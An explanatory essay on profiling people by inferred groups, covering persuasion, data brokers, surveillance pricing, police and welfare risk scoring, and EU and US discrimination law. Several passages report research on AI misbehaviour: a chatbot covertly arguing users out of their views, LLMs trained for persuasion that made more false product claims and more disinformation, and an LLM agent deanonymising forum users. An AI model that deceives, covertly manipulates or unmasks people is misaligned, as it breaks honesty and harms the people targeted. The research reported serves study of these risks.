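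People may follow an AI system without much persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 participants and an invented scenario, people deferred more to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant did not personalise its advice.

This suggests that tailoring to a person works only slightly better than tailoring to a group. If a model gains under half a point from reading someone's own reasons, it can't lose much when given only their group. In both of Caffier and colleagues' trials, readers found the model's appeals less persuasive when it had written them for the wrong group. A more accurate label therefore mainly helps the sender avoid that loss, rather than making an ordinary message irresistible.

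All of these experiments assign the subject at random and then measure how well the words persuade. A seller instead uses a label to find people who already care about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show how much persuasion depends on having an occasion to raise the subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

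After five weeks, only a third of these participants had seen the subject mentioned, and the researchers had to add economic news and suggested topics to the site to raise that share to 60%. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about the policy moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies.

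A lack of occasions to persuade people is less of an obstacle in commerce. A seller of remedies who sees the label "Recently initiated new medication" knows whom to write to and when, which the covert chatbot did not. None of the experiments measured how much more people buy when businesses use a discovered label to choose who receives an offer, although businesses build such labels for that purpose.

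### When the loop runs unattended

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to a model's honesty when software writes persuasive messages, measures how well they work and refines them. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write pairs of sales pitches. Another language model played twenty customers, each a different character, who read both pitches and chose one. They then retrained the writing models on the winning pitches, in one version also training them to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories.

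Retraining made Llama more persuasive. With the second method, its sales pitches to simulated customers beat those of the version that had not been retrained about 56% of the time. Real people choosing between pairs of product descriptions preferred the retrained model's in 520 of 925 cases, also 56%.

The share of pitches that misrepresented the product also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou found increases in nine of the ten cases across the two models and five kinds of misconduct. The largest was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. They correctly report this as a 188.6% increase, but the higher rate is still only about one post in 21. Disinformation fell in Llama's social media posts, the tenth case.

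The models were instructed to stay truthful, but one retrained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Training rewarded whichever pitch the customers chose, and a customer who sees only the pitches has no reason to prefer the honest one. If an extra 0.32% of pitches were misleading, a campaign of a million messages would contain 3,200 more misleading pitches. Hackenburg and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people in their 2025 experiments, where the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

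El and Zou did not write a separate pitch for each kind of customer. A business that did so would make false claims harder to catch, because only one segment would see each version, and rivals and journalists might never see it. The results also come from small models after one round of training. More capable models might know better what they should not make up, but if they also understood audiences better, they would find more quickly which made-up claims increase sales.

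### Groups named for a weakness

Persuasion changes what a person believes or wants, while exploitation uses a circumstance that makes her less able to turn down a bad deal, such as debt, illness, grief or addiction. The exploiter needs to find her at the right moment, but doesn't need a clever message. A dull advertisement for an expensive loan can work on someone whose rent is due tomorrow, so the modest effects found for tailored wording give little reassurance about exploitation.

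Companies sold lists of such groups before language models existed. In 2007 Charles Duhigg of the New York Times reported that the data company infoUSA had advertised a list of 4.7 million people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease, called "Suffering Seniors". In January 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a US criminal case. Its employees had sold lists covering more than 30 million people to fraudsters, including some who sent false prize notices to the elderly. Epsilon's software had predicted which people were most likely to respond, so better predictions would have led to more victims per letter. Nobody had to define gullibility, because the model could look for people who resembled those who had answered before.

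In *Data Brokers* (2014), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, studied nine companies that collect and sell information about people they usually don't deal with directly. One company had 3,000 segments for nearly every US consumer. Segment names included "Rural Everlasting", for older single people with little education or wealth, and "Diabetes Interest". The FTC pointed out that a shop could use "Diabetes Interest" to offer sugar-free products, while an insurer could use it to classify people as higher risks.

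Nine years later Jon Keegan and Joel Eastwood of The Markup, a news organisation, analysed a much longer catalogue in *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023). The catalogue, dated 2021, came from the website of Xandr, an advertising platform that Microsoft had bought, and listed about 650,000 segments that data companies offered to advertisers. Some segments described people by religion or illness, and others by state of mind, such as being "easily deflated" or feeling that they get a raw deal out of life. The catalogue does not show which segments advertisers bought or how many of the people in them fit the description.

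Later investigations found sensitive segments still on sale. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Joanne Kim of Duke University approached 37 brokers and found 11 willing to sell data on conditions such as depression. In January 2024 the FTC acted against InMarket, which tracked phones and sorted their owners into groups such as "wealthy and not healthy". In February 2025 Dell Cameron and Dhruv Mehrotra of Wired reported that Google's advertising software let clients target lists of Americans the list sellers believed were chronically ill or in financial distress, although Google's published rules ban such targeting.

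Data brokers' segments have often been inaccurate. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. On average, the segments found people with a desired trait between 0% and 77% more often than random selection did. Inaccurate segments give people some protection, because a lender looking for desperate borrowers wastes money on reaching people who are financially comfortable. That protection is weaker when messages cost almost nothing, since a fraudster can write to a thousand people to reach the fifty who are vulnerable. It also weakens as labels improve, and a bank that reads its customers' payments has much better data than a broker guessing from web browsing.

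Language models may also remove the need for a broker. Chen and colleagues used one to infer Australians' traits from the Facebook advertisements they had seen, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost of human judges. They describe how a coupon finder or other browser extension could collect such advertisements without users noticing. An extension that reads the page and sends it to a language model leaves almost no record for an investigator to find, unlike a purchase from a broker.

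The labels are also useful to honest businesses. A bank could offer a payment holiday to people labelled "struggling with debt", and a bookmaker could stop sending bonuses to people labelled "compulsive gambler". Whether a more accurate label helps or harms a person therefore depends on who holds it and how they earn their money.

### Prices set by group

A shop can also use a customer's group to decide what that customer pays. *Surveillance pricing* means using buyers' personal data to help set prices. A shop can do this without changing the listed price, by sending discounts to only some customers or by showing some customers more expensive products at the top of their search results.

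In January 2025 the FTC published initial findings from documents obtained from companies that supply pricing tools and advice, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. These companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing retailers. The tools could draw on a person's location, demographics, browsing and mouse movements. In a hypothetical example from the FTC, a shopper profiled as a new parent would see more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. The FTC used a hypothetical example because it could not disclose companies' confidential practices, so the findings describe what the tools can do but not how often shops charge new parents more.

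A later experiment found that prices varied without shoppers knowing. In December 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published the results of a test in which 437 volunteers used the grocery service Instacart to choose the same items from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said that it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, and it ended the tests that month. If so, this was not surveillance pricing, but a company could also use random tests to learn which groups tolerate higher prices.

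Economists point out that charging groups differently can help poorer buyers. Suppose an online course costs nothing to supply. Sixty better-off people would each pay up to $20 for it, twenty poorer people up to $14, and another twenty poorer people up to $10. The seller picks whatever price brings in the most money.

| What the seller knows | Prices | People who buy | Revenue | Buyers' total saving |
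|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $20 | 60 | $1,200 | $0 |
| Which group each person is in | $20 and $10 | 100 | $1,600 | $80 |
| The most each person would pay | $20, $14 and $10 | 100 | $1,680 | $0 |

The last column shows the total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. No poorer person buys the course at a single price, but all forty do when each group has its own price, and twenty of them pay $4 less than they were willing to. If the seller learns the most each person would pay, everyone still buys but the saving disappears, so the poorer buyers lose most of what they gained from group pricing.

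In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) used a randomised price experiment at a US recruitment website to set prices by customer characteristics, then tested these prices on new customers. Profits were 19% higher than under the best single price. More than 60% of customers paid less than they would have under that price, but customers as a whole were worse off. In simulations, finer data sometimes raised customers' total benefit and sometimes lowered it. The customers were businesses looking for staff, so those who paid less were not poor households.

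Charging people different prices can help those who can afford less if they are also the people who would refuse a high price, but often they are not. A parent with a feverish child at midnight will pay a high price for a thermometer whatever her income, and someone without a car can't easily compare shops. Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson of ProPublica reported in 2015 that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged different prices by postcode, and that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher one, although the company had not set prices by ethnicity. A group such as "recently initiated new medication" is likely to contain people who need a product more and earn less, and a seller who priced by need would charge them extra.

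Lawmakers have mostly responded to personalised pricing by requiring shops to tell customers about it. Under an EU directive that has applied since May 2022, online traders must disclose when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. New York began enforcing a similar law in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. The law requires the shops it covers to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". This requirement seems to cover prices based on a tag in a customer's profile. A shopper who reads the notice learns that her data affected the price, but not which group she is in or whether people outside it pay less.

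## Using the groups to watch people and pick suspects

Police forces, welfare offices and immigration authorities sort people into groups and use the results to decide whom to question, whose payments to stop and whom to detain. A wrong label from one of these agencies does far more harm than one that makes a shopper pay more, and the person labelled can't go elsewhere, as the shopper can.

### Looking for a person or for a type of person

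An officer looking for a suspect starts with a crime and some fact about who committed it. If a witness saw a red van leaving a burglary, the officer searches the vehicle register for red vans in the district. She will see some innocent people's records, but the crime limits whose records matter, and she can tell each van owner why she is asking.

An agency can also have software search a whole population's records for people who resemble past offenders, or who resemble nobody else, even before there is a crime to investigate. The software has to compare each person's record with the suspicious type to rule that person out, so it examines even the people it never flags. It also uses their records to work out what is normal. For example, to flag a household for unusually high electricity use, it needs to know how much other households use.

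In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, a commentary on German police law, Botta (2026) argues that the intrusion starts even earlier, when police merge their databases to prepare for analysis. The merged database holds data on suspects, victims, witnesses and uninvolved people together before anyone runs a query.

A person can write the definition of a suspicious type, or software can learn it from data. A court or a journalist can ask to see written criteria, but when software has learned the criteria, even the agency using it may not know what they are.

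### Why most flagged people are innocent

Suppose an agency holds records on 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are planning a violent crime. Its software correctly flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 people who are planning a violent crime and 99,990 who are not, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are planning one.

The general formula is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

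where *s* is the share of real targets that the software catches, *f* is its false-alarm rate, and *p* is the share of real targets in the population, here 0.0001. Because *p* is so small, the false alarms dominate the result.

| Targets caught | False-alarm rate | People flagged | Real targets among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 100,890 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100,990 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
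| 90% | 0.1% | 10,899 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1,900 | 900 | 47% |

Catching every target would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate would raise it a lot. Even so, the agency would have to cut that rate to about one in 11,000 before half of its flags were correct.

A flagged person is 89 times as likely to be a real target as someone picked at random, which might justify a quick look at a file. But if the agency arrested everyone flagged, it would arrest 111 innocent people for each real target. Even spending one working day checking each person would take a full year's work from about 460 officers.

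The example also assumes that the agency knows its error rates. Amnesty International's report *Automating Suspicion* (2026) points out that agencies often have no reliable record of who committed an offence. They train models on stand-ins, such as rearrest in place of reoffending, or mistakes on a benefits form in place of fraud. A model can predict form-filling mistakes very well and still be poor at finding fraudsters.

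### When the false alarms fall on one community

Suppose that half of the false alarms fall on a community of 500,000 people, 5% of the population, perhaps because its members phone relatives abroad more often. Real targets are no more common there than elsewhere. The software wrongly flags about 50,000 members, or one in ten, compared with about one in 190 people outside the community. If the flags fell independently, about a third of the community's four-person families would have at least one member wrongly flagged. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, so an evaluation that reported only that rate would not show the difference.

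A flag is also weaker evidence against a member of this community. About one in 1,100 flagged members is a real target, compared with one in 60 flagged people elsewhere. An officer who gives every flag the same weight will therefore treat the community's members more harshly than the evidence justifies.

The checks can then seem to confirm the pattern. Suppose officers check everyone the software flagged and find an unrelated minor offence in 5% of cases, both inside and outside the community. They will record about 2,500 offences in the community and about 2,500 in the rest of the population, which is nineteen times as large. Because officers would never have checked most people outside the community, a model trained on these records would estimate that its members offend at nineteen times the rate of everyone else, even though they behave the same way.

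### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). In 2018 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, obtained the phone app that officials use to enter data into the system and receive its instructions, and hired a security company to reverse engineer it. The organisation's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes what they found.

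The system appears to collect data on everyone in the region, including the movements of their phones, identity cards and vehicles. It sends officers to investigate people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than "normal", or leave their registered area without permission. Officials then decide which of the people on its lists to detain.

People wrote most of the categories that Human Rights Watch could see. Officials chose from a menu of 36 "person types", and the app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Much of the system seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to another person. The central system was "largely a black box", so Human Rights Watch could not tell how much it learned for itself.

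Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. According to the report, the platform had apparently flagged the people on the list, and officials had then evaluated them and sent them to "political education".

The Chinese authorities have claimed that their systems target terrorists "with precision", but most of the behaviour on the app's lists was lawful and had no clear connection with terrorism. Better detection would have found more people who use WhatsApp or have relatives abroad, and sent more of them to the officials who chose whom to detain. The false-alarm arithmetic assumes that the agency has good reason to look for what it is looking for. When it doesn't, greater accuracy does not help people.

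### Welfare offices

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using software to choose which childcare benefit claims to check for fraud. People had written "non-Dutch nationality" into it as a risk criterion. The software also had a self-learning part, which came to focus on lower-income households. According to Amnesty International, single parents in these households were hit especially hard. Deleting the nationality criterion would have left the learned part in place.

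The software only selected families for investigation. Much of the damage came afterwards, because officials treated small errors and missing paperwork as fraud and demanded that families pay money back. A more lenient rule on honest mistakes would have spared many families, regardless of how the software selected them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Since 2010, France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, has scored everyone who receives family or housing benefits. About 32 million people live in households that receive a payment from the fund. Scores run from 0 to 1, and investigators look into people with high ones. Being unemployed, having a low income, spending much of it on rent, and working while disabled all raise the score. CNAF's staff chose the candidate criteria, and a statistical model fitted to past checks set the weights.

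In October 2024 Amnesty International and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. By the time CNAF published the code of its current model in January 2026, the claimants had obtained an internal study from 2025 in which the fund acknowledged that the model had discriminatory effects. Outsiders can examine the criteria in the published code, but they would also need the outcomes of the checks to calculate how many false alarms there are in each group.

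Starting in 2013 or earlier, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to score benefit applicants. An investigation by journalists, supported by Amnesty, found that the system disproportionately flagged women, low earners, people without degrees, and people who were born abroad or had parents born abroad. The Swedish data-protection authority opened an inquiry, and the agency stopped using the system. Like the Dutch system, this one singled out people with foreign backgrounds, but more of it was learned from data, and nobody had to write a rule about nationality.

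### Police and immigration authorities

Until 2019, the Chicago police kept a "Strategic Subject List" that scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. Staff chose the inputs, such as a person's age at their latest arrest, and a statistical model weighted them. In 2016, Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version with 426 names. People on the list were no less likely than similar people to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list was supposed to guide prevention, but officers seem to have used it to find suspects.

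In April 2025 Wired reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was paying the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software to help it choose which people in the country unlawfully to deport first. Officials had written the priority categories, which included gang members and people who had overstayed their visas. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool for ICE, which shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score that rates only how likely they are to live at the listed address. Neither report shows whether the software also finds groups of its own.

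Police in several German states already use automated data analysis, and the federal government wants the same for its own forces. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a bill from May 2026, would let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) merge and analyse the police data it holds. Software could find links between people, groups, places and objects, and classify them. The BKA could do this only if facts pointed to a serious offence or to a person likely to commit one soon. It could direct the analysis at suspects and, with some restrictions, at witnesses, victims and contacts.

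The bill is closer to a search for a known suspect than the Xinjiang system is, because the analysis can start only in response to a particular crime or threat. The software can then work across the merged data, though. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that nothing in the bills stops officers from searching all the data to find one thing.

The bill leaves open whether people or software would define the suspicious groups, since it is deliberately neutral about products. A separate provision would let the BKA use personal data to train self-learning systems. The BKA would have to ensure that no "discriminatory algorithms" emerge or are used, and it could not make a seriously harmful decision based on automated analysis alone. But the government plans no evaluation of the law because it says parliament, supervisors and the courts already provide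 continuous oversight. Without an evaluation that counts false alarms by community, it is hard to see how anybody would know whether the BKA had complied with the ban on discriminatory algorithms.

Two other bills would extend similar powers to counter-terrorism and criminal proceedings. At a parliamentary hearing on all three bills, experts' views ranged from support to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). On 20 October 2026 the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned. In November experts were just as divided over a bill on using AI in migration administration.

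### The call for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International called on all governments to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. The ban would cover profiling based on hand-written rules as well as machine learning models, and would apply even if a person made the final decision.

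Amnesty gives two main reasons. The first is that the predictions are poor. It surveyed 133 academic publications and concluded that nobody can reliably predict which individuals will commit crime or benefit fraud. Better data or models might weaken this argument by improving the predictions for some offences, but when few people commit an offence, even a fairly accurate model will wrongly flag many others.

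Second, Amnesty argues that even a profile that is right about a group is wrong about many of its members, and that an agency that investigates those members treats them as suspects because they resemble other people. A human check at the end comes too late, because the agency has already singled the person out. People also tend to accept the software's output. Police in Spain use a scoring system to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again, and a 2014 study found that officers left the automatic score unchanged in 95% of cases.

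However, an agency that can't check everyone still has to choose whom to check, and officers' own judgement can also be unfair. In 2013 Amnesty itself reported that Dutch police were stopping people because of their ethnicity, without any algorithm. Checking people at random would spread the burden evenly, but in the example above it would take about 10,000 checks to find one real target. Amnesty would still allow investigations that start from concrete evidence about an individual. This keeps the most defensible police work but rules out finding offenders nobody has a lead on.

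Governments and police mostly argue from need. The German government argues that its forces hold more and more data, that automated analysis can reveal connections in complex terrorism and organised-crime cases, and that after an attack they must evaluate data as fast as possible. The detectives' union BDK, in *Wenn Kriminalität digital wird, muss der Staat nachziehen* (2026), welcomed the plans because criminals now work digitally and across borders. The civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) judged earlier drafts largely unconstitutional. The government's bill and the union's statement both predate Amnesty's report, and neither addresses the argument that an accurate profile can still wrong the people it covers. They make a good case for searching police files faster once there is a suspect, but a weaker one for using software to pick suspects.

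### From a group to a list of names

Banks and welfare offices know the names of the people they sort, but an agency or company that finds a group in public text, such as forum posts, often has only pseudonyms. Until recently, it would have needed a skilled investigator to identify each member, so it could name only a few.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models have removed this obstacle. They removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web access named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer for nearly all the rest. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

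They also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they tuned the methods so that 99% of the answers were correct, the one based on language models found 45.1% of the matches and an older statistical method found 0.1%. With 90% of answers correct, the language models found 68% of matches among 1,000 candidates and still found 55% among 89,000. People who had written more were easier to identify. In a test on film discussions, the method identified 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

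These people were easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, because many had made no effort to hide. Every person in the matching tests also had a true match in the pool, which a real investigator can't assume. But the agent also worked on some people who had reason to expect anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers ran the agent on 33 of these interviews and judged that it had named nine people correctly and two incorrectly.

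Suppose that software finds 500 pseudonymous accounts and labels them "warehouse workers discussing a union". Their employer could have an AI agent try to name them all for $500 to $2,000, at $1 to $4 per account. If the agent succeeded with a quarter of them, roughly the lowest rate in Lermen and colleagues' smaller tests, the employer would have 125 correct names and some wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues note that the models rely on clues that a skilled human would also spot. But because the process now costs less, a group description that once led to a few investigations can lead to a list of names.

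### People the system never flags

A profiling system can affect people who never appear on its lists. The IJOP app prompted officers to investigate the relatives of people who had obtained a new phone number or who had links abroad. Someone can therefore draw an officer's attention because a cousin got a new phone number, and may stop calling the cousin to avoid suspicion.

Many former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance. One man said people were frightened because they didn't know which apps or websites the authorities had banned. In Britain, where almost three-quarters of police forces use data to predict crime, Amnesty International reports that people avoid areas they know the police target. Amnesty regards this as a loss of freedom of association, since people meet less when they avoid their meeting places.

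Interviews like these show that the effect exists but not how large it is. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney measured a similar effect. After newspapers revealed the scale of US internet surveillance in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism suddenly fell by roughly a fifth or more. Reading those articles was legal, and almost none of the readers can have been under investigation. The study measured only reading, and people may react differently when they post or organise.

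Discovered groups could make this effect weaker or stronger. People who have never heard of the system won't change their behaviour because of it. But people who know that software is looking for suspicious types, and don't know what the types are, can't protect themselves by avoiding a few forbidden acts. A person can obey a written rule against WhatsApp by deleting it and still talk to her friends. If software has learned the rule, her safest course is to resemble everyone else, which means giving up whatever is unusual about her, including habits that no official would have thought to list.

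## What anti-discrimination law does with groups it does not list

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because software has put her in the segment "late-evening shoppers who make frequent small transfers". To win a discrimination case, she first has to find out that the segment exists and that it affected her. She then has to show that it stands in for a protected characteristic, because most anti-discrimination laws cover only the traits they list. Even then, she may lose if the lender had a good enough reason for using the segment. Lawmakers mostly had in mind employers and landlords who knew which groups they were treating worse, but this lender may not know.

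### Finding out that the group exists

In 1989 the European Court of Justice, which interprets EU law, ruled on the pay system at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and employees couldn't tell how managers had calculated the supplements. Men earned 6.85% more on average than women in the same pay grades. The Court held that when a pay system is this opaque, and women earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system isn't discriminatory.

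The same reasoning could apply to a model that nobody can explain. But the union in the Danfoss case had pay figures for both sexes, whereas a bank's customers can't see one another's terms, and often nobody has a record of their ethnicity.

Galina Meister had no figures. A German company twice turned down the Russian-born engineer for a software job without interviewing her, and she suspected that the reason was her sex, age or origin. In 2012 the Court ruled that she had no right to know whom the company had hired instead, but that a judge could count the company's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. The ruling helps people who suspect discrimination, but not a customer who receives an ordinary refusal and does not suspect that a segment exists.

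Public bodies can sometimes find out more. Finland's non-discrimination ombudsman investigated a credit company that had refused a man a loan for an online purchase, and took the case to a tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal found that the company had scored him using statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. The ombudsman could see these traits in the scoring method. If the company had used a group discovered by an AI system, the ombudsman would also have had to work out who was in it.

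American lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. A lender could truthfully write "frequent small transfers", and the applicant would still not know who else makes such transfers.

### Europe's closed lists

The main EU directives on discrimination cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For the sale of goods and services, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A bank that charged more to a customer segment that served as a proxy for age would not break these directives, although Germany and some other countries have stricter national laws.

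The Court of Justice has kept firmly to the list of protected grounds. Sonia Chacón Navas lost her job at a Spanish catering company after eight months of sick leave. In 2006 the Court held that sickness is not the same as disability and that judges could not add it to the list by analogy. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, said that his municipality had dismissed him for being obese. In 2014 the Court ruled that obesity is not a protected ground, but that it can amount to a disability if it hinders a person's working life over a long period. It left the Danish court to decide whether Kaltoft's obesity did.

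In 2008 Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, got a more favourable ruling. She said her employer had treated her worse than other parents because her son was disabled. The Court held that the ban on disability discrimination could protect her even though she was not disabled. It also repeated that protection could not extend beyond the listed grounds.

The fourth case concerned a combination of listed traits. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, belonged to a pension scheme that paid a surviving spouse or civil partner only if the couple had formalised their relationship before the member turned 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, and Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, so he could not have met the condition. The Court ruled in 2016 that the scheme did not discriminate by age or sexual orientation, and that the two grounds could not combine into a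 new category of discrimination when neither amounted to discrimination alone.

Wachter concludes from these cases that the Court is unlikely to add groups such as video gamers or dog owners, let alone groups that nobody can understand. After *Chacón Navas*, an employer who rejected everyone with the label "recently initiated new medication" from the Amazon data would not automatically be discriminating by disability. An applicant could rely on the disability ground if she had a lasting condition that limited her working life, but not if she was just taking antibiotics for a fortnight.

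*Parris* may cause more trouble for discovered groups, because clustering is good at finding people who share several traits. Xenidis (2021) argues in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination* that profiling is likely to produce more discrimination on several grounds at once. This was already common in 2015, when about a quarter of the discrimination reported in an EU survey involved more than one ground. Decisions based on a segment made up mostly of older migrant women could harm them badly while barely changing the averages for all women, all migrants and all older people. Wachter adds that a business could deliberately draw groups so mixed that no protected group appears to suffer more than others.

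### When the group stands for a listed trait

The claimant has a better chance if she can link her segment to a listed characteristic. In a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ put its meters on poles six or seven metres up, too high for residents to read. Elsewhere it put them at eye level. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained. In 2015 the Court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, because the practice disadvantaged her along with the Roma residents.

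*CHEZ* matters for discovered groups because such groups rarely consist only of people from one protected group. If a court decided that the lender's segment was a proxy for ethnicity, the 315 members from outside the minority might also be able to sue, even though the lender did not refuse them because of their own background.

The Court also indicated that the meter policy would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had adopted it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. A claimant would find it hard to show such reasons for a segment that is 37% minority and that software found by itself. The claimant would more likely allege indirect discrimination, by showing that a neutral rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. EU law sets no fixed threshold for that disadvantage. Comparing the lender's approval rates would show a judge little difference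 between the groups, but comparing its refusal rates would show a ratio of 19 to 1.

Whether a case counts as direct or indirect discrimination matters because a business can justify indirect discrimination if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and the better the segment predicts defaults, the more easily the lender can defend using it as an appropriate means. A more accurate model therefore makes an indirect discrimination claim harder to win, even if the lender refuses the same number of minority applicants. The claimant could still argue that a less harmful method would have worked nearly as well.

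Direct discrimination has no such general defence. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if statistics supported the difference. From December 2012 insurers had to stop, however accurate their statistics were. European Commission guidance still allowed them to use factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if these were risk factors in their own right. A discovered segment that predicts accidents only because it is mostly male would not meet that condition, but an insurer has little incentive to find out why a segment predicts accidents.

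### Lists with open endings

Two European texts have lists that judges could extend. One is Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, including sex, race, property, birth and genetic features. Xenidis sees Article 21 as a possible answer to new patterns of disadvantage that profiling may create. But the Charter binds EU institutions, and binds member states only when they implement EU law. In 2018 the Court allowed an individual to rely on Article 21 against a private employer, but that case concerned religion, which the directives already list. When Kaltoft's lawyers looked for a broader principle that would cover obesity, the Court said that EU law had none.

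Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law, ends its list of protected grounds with "other status". The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this phrase broadly. In *Clift v United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted that a prisoner's sentence length was a status because the protection was not limited to traits people are born with. A group discovered by software might qualify if someone could identify what its members share, but the software often cannot provide that information.

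Article 14 applies only where another Convention right is involved, and people must bring their complaints against states, so it is of little direct use against a shop that sets prices by segment. It could be more useful against welfare scoring like that of France's family benefits fund, because the Strasbourg court treats benefit payments as property that the Convention protects.

National parliaments could fill some of the gaps, but Germany does not seem about to do so. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticise the draft reform of the country's General Equal Treatment Act for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. Their examples include a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its face-recognition check failed to recognise him. The draft was still under discussion in November 2026.

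The driver could try to sue under the existing Act, which covers ethnic origin, because a law doesn't have to mention algorithms to cover them. The omission of algorithms matters more for evidence, because a person who suspects that a discovered segment affected her doesn't know what data it used or whom else it affected. A reform could have given her a right to ask.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

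American law draws a similar line between direct discrimination, called disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, called disparate impact. To prove disparate treatment, a claimant generally has to show that somebody acted because of the trait, but showing that they knew a policy would hurt one group is not enough. A lender that picked the late-evening segment to avoid an ethnic minority would be liable even if it never mentioned ethnicity. If the software found the segment and the lender noticed only that it predicted defaults, a disparate treatment claim would probably fail.

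A disparate impact claim does not require proof of motive. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or test scores for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones and had no demonstrated connection to the work. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991. A worker first shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

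Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that employers using data mining would often pass the second step, because data mining is designed to find what predicts good performance. As in Europe, more accurate predictions give the employer a stronger defence. The third step could help applicants in theory, since software can search for a model that is nearly as accurate and has less unequal results. But a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the model needed to run that search.

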